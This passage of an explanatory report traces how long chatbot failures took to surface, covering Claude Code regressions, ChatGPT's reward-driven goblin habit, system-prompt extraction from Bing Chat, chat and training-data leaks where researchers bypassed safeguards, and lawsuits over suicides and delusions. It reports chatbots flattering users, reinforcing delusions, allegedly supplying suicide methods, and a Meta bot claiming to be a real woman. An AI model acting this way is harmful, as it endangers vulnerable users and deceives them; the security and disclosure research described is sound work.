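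Some outside engineers thought a lack of basic testing was part of the explanation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Hearn was judging from the published material, and Anthropic may have had tests it did not show. Conventional testing might have caught at least the compiler bug, because checking that the most likely word survives the selection step requires no judgement about the quality of Claude's prose.

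### Claude Code (March and April 2026)

Seven months later Anthropic explained another decline, this time in Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not in the API. Three changes were responsible: a lower default reasoning effort, which was live for 34 days; a bug that kept deleting old reasoning, which was live for 15 days; and a limit on the length of answers, which was live for 4 days.

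| Change | Live from | Live until | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Only the first two overlapped, for twelve days. The reasoning bug affected only people who had left a session idle for over an hour, while the lower effort affected anyone who kept the default setting. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use of the product.

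Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting deliberately. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it told users about the change in a dialog box. However, it misjudged what users wanted. They soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, yet most left the setting alone even after Anthropic made it more prominent. Anthropic eventually restored the earlier default.

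The reasoning bug got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One existed only inside the company, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its own review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

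Engineers already looking into the complaints discovered the length limit's effect by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running the wider evaluations that showed the 3% drop.

Anthropic published all this on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's earlier communications had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. He called a month's wait for the explanation "crummy". Many users suspected that the company had been rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said that the faults had specific technical causes and that it does not deliberately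 degrade its models.

Meanwhile, users had tried to measure the decline themselves. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public issue tracker on 2 April, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The analysis behind it covered 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. According to a version posted by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Claude itself wrote the report from the user's logs.

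The most useful measure in it is the number of files Claude read per edit, since a careful programmer looks at the surrounding code before changing anything. This number fell from 6.6 in the two weeks ending 12 February to 2.8 over the next three weeks and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

The report blamed a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team replied that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. The logs no longer contained the reasoning, so Claude may have wrongly inferred that the reasoning had stopped. Cherny pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to reason.

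Anthropic's post-mortem does not mention the February change. The decline in the user's logs began before 4 March, so either the official list of causes is incomplete or something else was happening in February, and the logs are not enough to tell which. The number of reads per edit had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first week and the second, before the February change, which suggests that this ratio varies a lot with the task. The user also went from running at most three sessions at once in February to running between five and ten or more in early March, on more projects. The analysis is good evidence that this user's results got worse, but weak evidence of when the fault was introduced and what it was.

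It is difficult to give a single discovery delay for Claude Code. The report mentions an independent complaint of a regression on 8 March, which would be four days after the effort change. For the reasoning bug, users described forgetfulness and repetition, but amid many other complaints that had begun before the bug existed. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have identified the length limit as a separate problem during the four days it was in place, and the company disclosed it seven days after launch.

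Some users still had doubts after the fixes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who found the length instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. It also mentions complaints, which the post-mortem does not address, that Claude Code was passing tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than expected.

### ChatGPT's goblins (November 2025 to April 2026)

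Of the four faults, the least harmful took the longest to explain. After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI checked ChatGPT's verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time, and the company did not look for the cause.

The habit of mentioning goblins became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI launched by mid-March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 reported seeing the word three times in four messages, including a warning that something "turns into legal goblins fast", and linked to Reddit threads with many similar reports. OpenAI's staff also noticed, and this time they investigated the cause.

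OpenAI found that 66.7% of all mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, although Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. Nerdy's prompt called for playful language, which explained some of the difference but not why mentions were also increasing in conversations that didn't use Nerdy.

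OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from training that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers as in Nerdy ones. OpenAI thinks the problem then got worse because rewarded answers contained goblins, some of the model's answers became examples for later training, and the next model learned from those examples to mention goblins routinely.

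OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy personality, yet still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. In Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. It was odd enough to attract attention. On 29 April, OpenAI explained what had happened.

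No test checked for the goblins, so the habit didn't show up the way OpenAI says some bugs do, as a sudden fall in a test score that points back to a particular change. Its start is uncertain for the same reason. Gizmodo says that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which would put the first sightings well before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI allows that the pattern may have begun earlier. If GPT-5.1 is the first faulty version, and the discussions after GPT-5.4 count as public discovery, the delay was around four months. It would be shorter if others had taken up an earlier thread, and could be longer if an earlier version was faulty.

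### From symptom to cause

In all four cases, somebody noticed the symptom well before the developer could explain it.

| Case | First faulty change | Users notice | Full explanation | Launch to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | Within two days | 2 May 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude's infrastructure bugs | 5 August 2025 | A few complaints in early August, many from 29 August | 17 September 2025 | 43 days |
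| Claude Code's decline | 4 March 2026 | Within days | 23 April 2026 | 50 days |
| ChatGPT's goblins | November 2025, or earlier | By spring 2026, some perhaps a year before | 29 April 2026 | More than five months |

A developer can sometimes fix a fault without understanding it. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o while it was still working out what had gone wrong, because the flattery had become much worse immediately after a single update, which the company could undo. Rolling back was harder for Claude Code, where several changes had gone out within weeks of one another. It was harder still for the goblin habit, which had spread over several generations of OpenAI's models. Returning to a version from before the habit would have meant giving up months of other improvements.

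Users can spot symptoms much more easily than causes. They were right that Claude had got worse in both 2025 and 2026, but many blamed deliberate cost-cutting, and the most thorough outside analysis apparently mistook a change in the display for a change in the model. Mistaken explanations can slow repairs, because a company that knows an accusation is false may take the underlying complaint less seriously. Still, Anthropic says that users' feedback and specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the 2026 faults.

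These accounts depend heavily on an investigation having taken place, as Claude Code's length limit shows. The limit had passed the usual tests, and engineers caught it within four days because weeks of complaints about other faults had led them to test the prompt line by line. Had Anthropic introduced it in a month with few complaints, it might have stayed much longer, and there would have been no post-mortem recording its dates.

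## Security disclosures: leaked system prompts, chat histories and training data

Security researchers and hobbyists probe chatbots for material that the developer or its users meant to keep private, and their reports often include exact dates. They usually obtain a new chatbot's system prompt within a day or two of launch. Leaks of users' conversations were discovered within hours in one case and after an unknown time in several others. Text that models had memorised during training went unnoticed for months.

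### System prompts

Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Bing Chat to write out its system prompt on 8 February 2023, the day after the chatbot's launch, according to an Ars Technica report that l33tdawg (2023) reposted as *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack*. Willison (2023) had quoted the prompt by 9 February. It gave the chatbot's name as Sydney and included instructions not to disclose that name and to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Discovery therefore took one or two days, although the name alone had been public since the complaint from India in November 2022.

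More recent prompts have come out just as fast. OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT on 29 July 2025, and Willison (2026), whose weblog collects such prompts, obtained its instructions the same day. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, from the newsletter AlphaSignal, reports that within about a day someone known as Pliny the Liberator had posted a 1,585-line text that he described as the model's full prompt.

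System prompts leak quickly because the service places the same text at the start of every conversation. Anyone with access can try to extract it as soon as the service launches, without waiting for a rare condition to expose a fault. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, spent less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4. Many people try, and only one needs to succeed, because that person can post the text publicly.

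Some developers make little effort to keep their system prompts secret. Willison thinks OpenAI has mostly stopped trying, and xAI's Igor Babuschkin once wrote that the company deliberately left Grok's prompt unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. A delay of one day therefore mainly reflects how soon people start looking. It may also make searchers seem slightly more successful than they are, since failed attempts are seldom reported.

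Searching a system prompt on launch day cannot reveal lines that the developer adds later. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, but when it explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it blamed wording that Willison could not find anywhere in the published history. Two days earlier, he had guessed that the cause was a pair of instructions that did appear there. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and outsiders learned of the missing lines only from its explanation, after the episode was over.

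### Checking that a prompt is real

A chatbot may have made up a system prompt that a user extracts from it, since language models can write plausible prompts. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* raised this possibility about the prompt Liu extracted. Liu replied to similar doubts that the chatbot repeatedly gave much the same wording. On 14 February, a week after launch, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the prompt was genuine, according to a copy of the Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database.

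Without confirmation, testers usually do what Liu did: they ask in several different ways and compare the results, because separately invented texts are unlikely to agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on prompts they already knew, training a second model to judge each extracted text by how well it agreed with the others. Its confident judgments were correct more than 90% of the time for all but one of the models they compared, and about 80% of the time for the other.

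An extracted system prompt can be wrong even when repeated attempts produce the same text. In July 2025 a user showed Willison what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok. Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, in which case every attempt could return that prompt instead.

A copy from another source is better evidence. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's published prompts do not cover Claude Code or Claude Cowork. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead compared a prompt they had extracted from one part of Claude Code with text that others had recovered from the program's files. The two scored 0.94 on a measure of similarity in meaning, although the wording differed. That is close enough to learn the gist of a prompt's instructions, but it would not be close enough to test whether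 a particular sentence caused a failure.

A model's behaviour sometimes confirms that a hidden prompt exists. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API without supplying the date himself, and it answered correctly, so OpenAI must have been adding text of its own. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what seemed to be that text. Willison could not reproduce the extraction, but he judged the text probably accurate because an odd phrase in it, "desired oververbosity", also appeared in earlier leaks from ChatGPT.

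### Chat histories

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI changed a ChatGPT server and accidentally began showing some users the titles of other people's conversations. The server used a shared pool of connections to a temporary store of frequently used data. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next user's request could receive it. The change sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline the same day. The company gives the period of exposure as 1 a.m. to 10 a.m., so discovery took at most nine hours.

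The same bug also exposed payment details, a more serious leak that took longer to find. After a deeper investigation that week, OpenAI announced that 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in those nine hours might have had payment details shown to others, including names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. Some of these details had gone out in confirmation emails sent to the wrong people.

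The bug was in a widely used software library and existed before OpenAI's change, but the change made it much more likely to do harm. OpenAI had confirmed no misaddressed emails from before 20 March but could not rule out a few. If there were any, part of the leak went unnoticed for more than nine hours.

Anyone who saw a stranger's chat titles could tell at once that something was wrong, and could guess that strangers might be seeing theirs. Leaks through shared links give the victim no such sign. When a user shares a conversation, the service creates a copy with its own web address. The link works as expected when a friend opens it, but a search engine may also have added the page to its index, where the user has no reason to look.

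In 2025, search engines indexed conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. OpenAI had offered a checkbox that made a shared chat discoverable by search engines, and many people seem to have ticked it without understanding what it did. Fast Company reported the indexing on 30 July, and OpenAI had removed the option by the next day. Fortune (2025) puts the number of indexed conversations at over 4,500, and CPO Magazine at over 100,000.

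OpenAI called the option a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*), but it is not clear when the experiment began. Search Engine Land describes a quiet rollout. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* reports that an OpenAI help page had at one point stated that shared links were not designed to appear in public search results. Measuring the delay from the day ChatGPT first allowed sharing would therefore probably overstate it, but there is no firm date for the checkbox's introduction.

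Forbes (2025) revealed on 20 August that Grok's share button, which had no checkbox, made each conversation available to search engines without warning. By then, Google had indexed an estimated 370,000 of them. The delay should be measured from the day the button started publishing chats, but that day is not firmly known either. The number of indexed chats suggests that the leak was not new. The Grok leak was much larger than ChatGPT's, but it took another three weeks to become public after the ChatGPT news had shown people what to search for.

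The pages also exposed other kinds of failures. Fortune found one conversation in which Grok had given a user instructions for making an illegal drug, against xAI's terms of service. Probably only that user and whoever received the link had known about it until someone searched for shared chats.

In June 2025, users of Meta's AI chatbots posted text conversations, audio clips and images to a public feed, seemingly by accident, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026). Anyone who opened the feed could see the leak, though the people who had posted may not have noticed it.

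On the weekend of 25 and 26 July 2026, members of a Reddit forum found that a certain Google search phrase produced a long list of shared Claude conversations. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, according to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). By Monday afternoon, Axios could no longer find conversations this way but could still find documents and small apps that people had made with Claude. Many of the conversations also remained open to anyone who already had the link.

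Anthropic disputed that this was a leak. It said it gives search engines no list of shared chats, nobody can guess the addresses, and a page becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can see it. On this view, users had published the conversations themselves. But many people treat a link as a private message, and Anthropic had reason to know this because Forbes had reported the same problem with Claude a year earlier. Users, rather than the company, again appear to have reported the problem in 2026.

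A search engine leaves evidence that anyone can find, but someone who breaks into a system and copies conversations has good reason to keep quiet. The victims may notice nothing until the thief uses or sells the conversations.

### Training data

Language models memorise some passages of their training text and can reproduce them word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that ChatGPT had memorised far more than tests had suggested. They spent $200 on queries using an unusual kind of prompt and recovered over 10,000 different passages from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model used in ChatGPT. The longest had more than 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details of real people, such as email addresses or phone numbers. They roughly estimated that a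 better-funded attacker could have extracted about a gigabyte of text.

As with system prompts, the researchers had to show that the model was not making things up. They compared its output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes), or about 37 English words. They had found no accidental match longer than 25 tokens in news articles too recent to be in the largest datasets, and they doubled that number to be safe. Their count is probably too low, because a manual web search found 150 of 494 sample outputs online, while the automatic comparison had found only 70.

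Existing tests would have missed the problem. When the researchers adapted the standard method to ChatGPT, just 0.02% of its output was copied text, compared with at least 0.85% for a related model with less chat training. They then gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages they knew it had memorised. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the related model completed 75%. Chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it, so ChatGPT appeared to be the most private model in the study when it was actually the least private.

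A model can leak training data for as long as it is in use. It memorises the text before launch, and ordinary use doesn't remove or reveal it. Even when a copied paragraph appears, a reader who doesn't know the original sees only fluent prose. Nasr's team noticed strange output from ChatGPT on 11 July 2023 but did not realise until 31 July that it was training data. Other researchers independently found the same behaviour in early August, and at least one posted about it, but they did not recognise the text as training data. When the team's study came out on 28 November, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users.

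The flaw existed by 11 July 2023, so it took at least 140 days to become public. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, and if its first version already had the flaw, the delay was almost a year.

Later models also leaked training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In their best runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most attempts with other books recovered far less, usually under a tenth of the text. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and recovered nothing.

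The researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. The Gemini run cost about $2.44. An ordinary user could have found the Gemini leak soon after launch by asking for a whole book and comparing the output with the original.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version label is dated 19 February 2025, and the study appeared in January 2026, which suggests a delay of more than ten months. The model was gone from Claude's chat interface by 29 November 2025, so people who had used it only there learned of the leak after they had lost access to the model.

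Claims about memorisation can also be exaggerated. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, published in March 2026, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 extra training on some books, tested them on 81 others, and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. It counted matches of only five words, and a phrase as ordinary as "two cups on the table" can match by chance. The prompts also contained detailed summaries that might have given away some of the wording. With 100 attempts for every excerpt, each model wrote about 100 times as much text as the book contained, which made chance matches more likely.

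Cooper co-authored both earlier studies, and so has a stake in how researchers measure memorisation. But the objection is strong, because *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* lacks the control experiments that would show how many matches arise without memorisation. Cooper accepts a separate finding that the models reproduced unbroken passages of hundreds of words. So the leak was probably real, but its reported size is unreliable. Cooper raised some concerns privately with the lead author in March and went public in September, after people considering lawsuits had asked about using the paper as evidence.

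### Telling the developer first

Nasr et al. and Ahmed et al. both reported their findings to the developers before publishing them. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is standard in computer security. The finder reports a flaw privately, waits for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, and then publishes. The wait gives the developer a chance to repair the flaw before others learn to exploit it. It also deliberately makes public discovery later than first discovery.

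| Event | Memorised text in ChatGPT | Books in four models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers first notice | 11 July 2023 | August 2025 |
| They tell the developers | 30 August 2023 | 9 September 2025 |
| The waiting period ends | 28 November 2023 | 9 December 2025 |
| They publish | 28 November 2023 | January 2026 |

Nasr's team deliberately waited for 90 of the 140 days between first noticing the ChatGPT flaw and publishing it. Comparing the full 140 days with the delay for a failure like Grok's, which users posted about immediately, makes the memorised text look harder to find than it was. But the wait explains only part of the difference. If the flaw dates from ChatGPT's launch, more than seven months passed before the team noticed it.

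Delaying disclosure is most useful when the developer can fix the flaw in time and nobody else finds it first, but neither is certain. Other researchers had come across ChatGPT's odd behaviour before OpenAI was notified. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all acknowledged the warning from Ahmed and colleagues, yet the method still worked on some of the systems when the waiting period ended. A developer can quickly block a particular prompt, but the memorised text stays in the model, and a different prompt may extract it. During the delay, users and authors do not know about the risk.

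Liu published Bing's prompt without waiting, and doing so could have caused little harm. A private warning would have mattered more for the shared Claude conversations. People learned from posts on Reddit and X that their chats were exposed, but strangers also learned how to find those chats while Google still listed them.

Coordinated disclosure leaves unusually good records because researchers who follow it normally publish the date they first noticed the flaw, which is missing from most other cases. But someone who found the same flaw earlier and meant to exploit it would publish nothing, so the date shows only when the first person willing to report the flaw noticed it.

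## Court files and investigations: harms that took months to surface

Failures in private conversations have usually become public through a lawsuit, long after launch, because outsiders cannot read what a chatbot has written to a troubled person over several months. Outsiders can check other failures themselves by testing a leaked system prompt or repeating a request for a picture. The delay before a lawsuit was about fifteen months for GPT-4o's answers to a suicidal teenager and about two years for a similar case involving Character.AI. Reporters exposed bad legal advice from New York City's chatbot after five months, and the public learned of Meta's rules for chats with children only through a leak.

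### Teenagers' deaths after long use

Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and grew attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. The public learned of the case when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, eight months after his death and 25 months after the service opened.

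A 13-year-old girl in Colorado died three months before Setzer, also after long conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Her death became public after his because her family did not sue until September 2025, almost a year after Garcia.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began confiding suicidal thoughts to it that November. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his phone. Their lawyer told People magazine that the family had learned of ChatGPT's role "only by chance", according to CafeMom's *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide* (2025). They sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, discouraged him from talking to his family and offered to help write a suicide note. If the fault dates from the launch of GPT-4o in May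 2024, as their complaint implies, it took about fifteen months to become public.

| Person | Service | First use | Death | Lawsuit | Death to lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl in Colorado, 13 | Character.AI | 2023 | November 2023 | September 2025 | 22 months |
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI | April 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 | 8 months |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | September 2024 | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 4½ months |
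| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | 2023 | 22 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | Almost 6 months |

The intervals in the last column include the time lawyers needed to prepare a case, so a family may have known of the conversations well before it sued. The two later intervals are shorter, perhaps because news of the first suits gave bereaved parents a reason to look at chat histories and because lawyers had gained experience with such cases. Four cases are too few to establish a trend.

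Families do not always check chatbot conversations soon after a death. A 29-year-old American woman died in February 2025 after months of talking to a ChatGPT therapist named Harry, and her parents discovered the conversations five months later. By contrast, the press reported a Belgian man's death in March 2023 within weeks, because his widow found six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai and shared them with journalists.

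The Habib case shows how little a single answer can reveal. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese schoolboy, discussed Stoic philosophy with ChatGPT. His father told the broadcaster KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Neither word would alarm a parent. The family alleges that the chatbot introduced existential ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers, and that in late March 2026 it carried on after he asked whether he should kill himself.

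*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) describes a family that said it received no information for three months after Lebanese police examined their son's devices following his death. "We felt that our son is totally safe," his father said. The boy, Habib, had used ChatGPT since 2023, through several generations of models, so it is hard to say which launch to count from.

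### What the companies knew and how they responded

OpenAI had far more information about Adam Raine's conversations than his parents did. Its software scored his messages for signs of self-harm as he wrote them. According to the parents' complaint, which Tech Policy Press quotes, the software flagged 377 messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025.

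If these figures are right, OpenAI had a warning roughly eight months before the public learned of the case. A flag shows that a message concerns self-harm but doesn't show that the chatbot answered badly, because a good answer may also mention suicide. Still, such a steep rise in flags on one teenager's account would have given a reviewer good reason to read the conversation.

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI first offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the complaint. The company also announced plans for parental controls and changes to how ChatGPT handles people in crisis, and acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using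 it, and that he had got around its warnings by claiming to be writing fiction.

Character.AI announced new safety measures when Garcia sued, and in November 2025, more than three years after its launch, it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies also settled several other families' cases on undisclosed terms, without admitting liability in the court filings, according to Fortune (2026).

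The cases against OpenAI are further from being resolved. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases the plaintiffs described in their request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of the five died between June and August 2025, and their families sued that November.

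By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits. The court had approved the plaintiffs' legal team only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI claims. OpenAI says that product liability law, which sets stricter standards, does not apply.

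### Delusions that chatbots reinforced

Chatbots can also encourage a user's delusions, for example by agreeing that strangers are spying on them or that they have made a world-changing discovery. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned of this in a 2023 editorial, when there was little evidence that it was happening. Rolling Stone published accounts from affected families in May 2025, and the New York Times followed in June. Psychiatrists were describing cases among their own patients by that summer.

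Delusions involving ChatGPT came to light about a year after GPT-4o's launch. The delay was shorter if the trouble mainly began with the more flattering versions of spring 2025, the worst of which OpenAI withdrew that April. People with these delusions rarely complain about the chatbot, because they believe it is right. Some wrote to reporters at the New York Times about what they believed ChatGPT had helped them uncover. Complaints came from relatives, who saw the change in behaviour but often not the conversations.

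The delusions also take time to form. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs against OpenAI, says two of its clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, developed psychosis over several months of use. It says Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information.

One case became public faster because the user had posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut on 5 August 2025. In the conversations, ChatGPT had supported his belief that his mother was plotting against him. The Wall Street Journal used the videos in a report about three weeks after the killing. Two lawsuits followed, one for each estate, and the federal one was still going ahead in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull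 plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how common such conversations are. It said that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap. With around 800 million weekly users, the percentages correspond to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

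OpenAI produced the estimates by defining each kind of conversation with the help of clinicians and searching its traffic for matches. It warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a great deal. For example, if the search wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would add 400,000 people a week, which is most of the 560,000.

The estimates also do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people with psychosis or mania use it, and some would have had the same symptoms without it. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or follow users over time.

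In a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine had gone to hospital and three had died. OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis and mania is more than 10,000 times as large. That figure is based on possible signs in conversations rather than crises, but the reporters probably found only a small part of the serious harm.

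### Bad advice from an airline and a city

A single answer from an institution's chatbot can do harm and still take a long time to become public. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused his claim.

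An Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The public learned of the mistake a year later, when a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

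The public found out at least fifteen months after the chatbot became faulty, since it was already faulty when Moffatt used it. Air Canada and Moffatt both knew within three months of that use. Few people would go to a tribunal over several hundred dollars, and a customer who accepted the airline's refusal would have left no public record. The chatbot may not have used a language model. It gave the advice shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked.

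New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. On 29 March 2024, about five and a half months later, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. For example, the chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. When ten Markup staff members separately asked the voucher question, all ten got the wrong answer.

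Any lawyer who tried these questions could have found the fault on the first day, because the chatbot was open to the public and the errors were easy to repeat. But business owners used it because they did not know the rules. An owner who followed the advice might learn it was wrong only from a fine or a worker's complaint, and a worker who lost tips might never learn why. The city kept the chatbot online after the report and strengthened its warnings about possible errors.

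### Meta's rules for chats with children

Developers sometimes decide to allow harmful chatbot behaviour. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but prohibited describing sexual acts to them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them.

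The behaviour had already become public in April 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. The leak later showed that Meta's own standards allowed some romantic conversations with children, whereas readers of the Journal's story could have taken the behaviour for a failure of safeguards.

When a company tests its chatbot against rules that permit harmful answers, those answers pass, so more testing would not have uncovered the problem at Meta. Someone had to object to the rules themselves, and only people inside Meta could read them. The date Meta wrote them is not public, so the delay before discovery is unknown.

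Reuters also reported that day on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive difficulties. He fell while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and given him an address. He died on 28 March 2025, four and a half months before the report. Meta's rules did not prohibit its chatbots from claiming to be real people.

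### How lawsuits bring out private records

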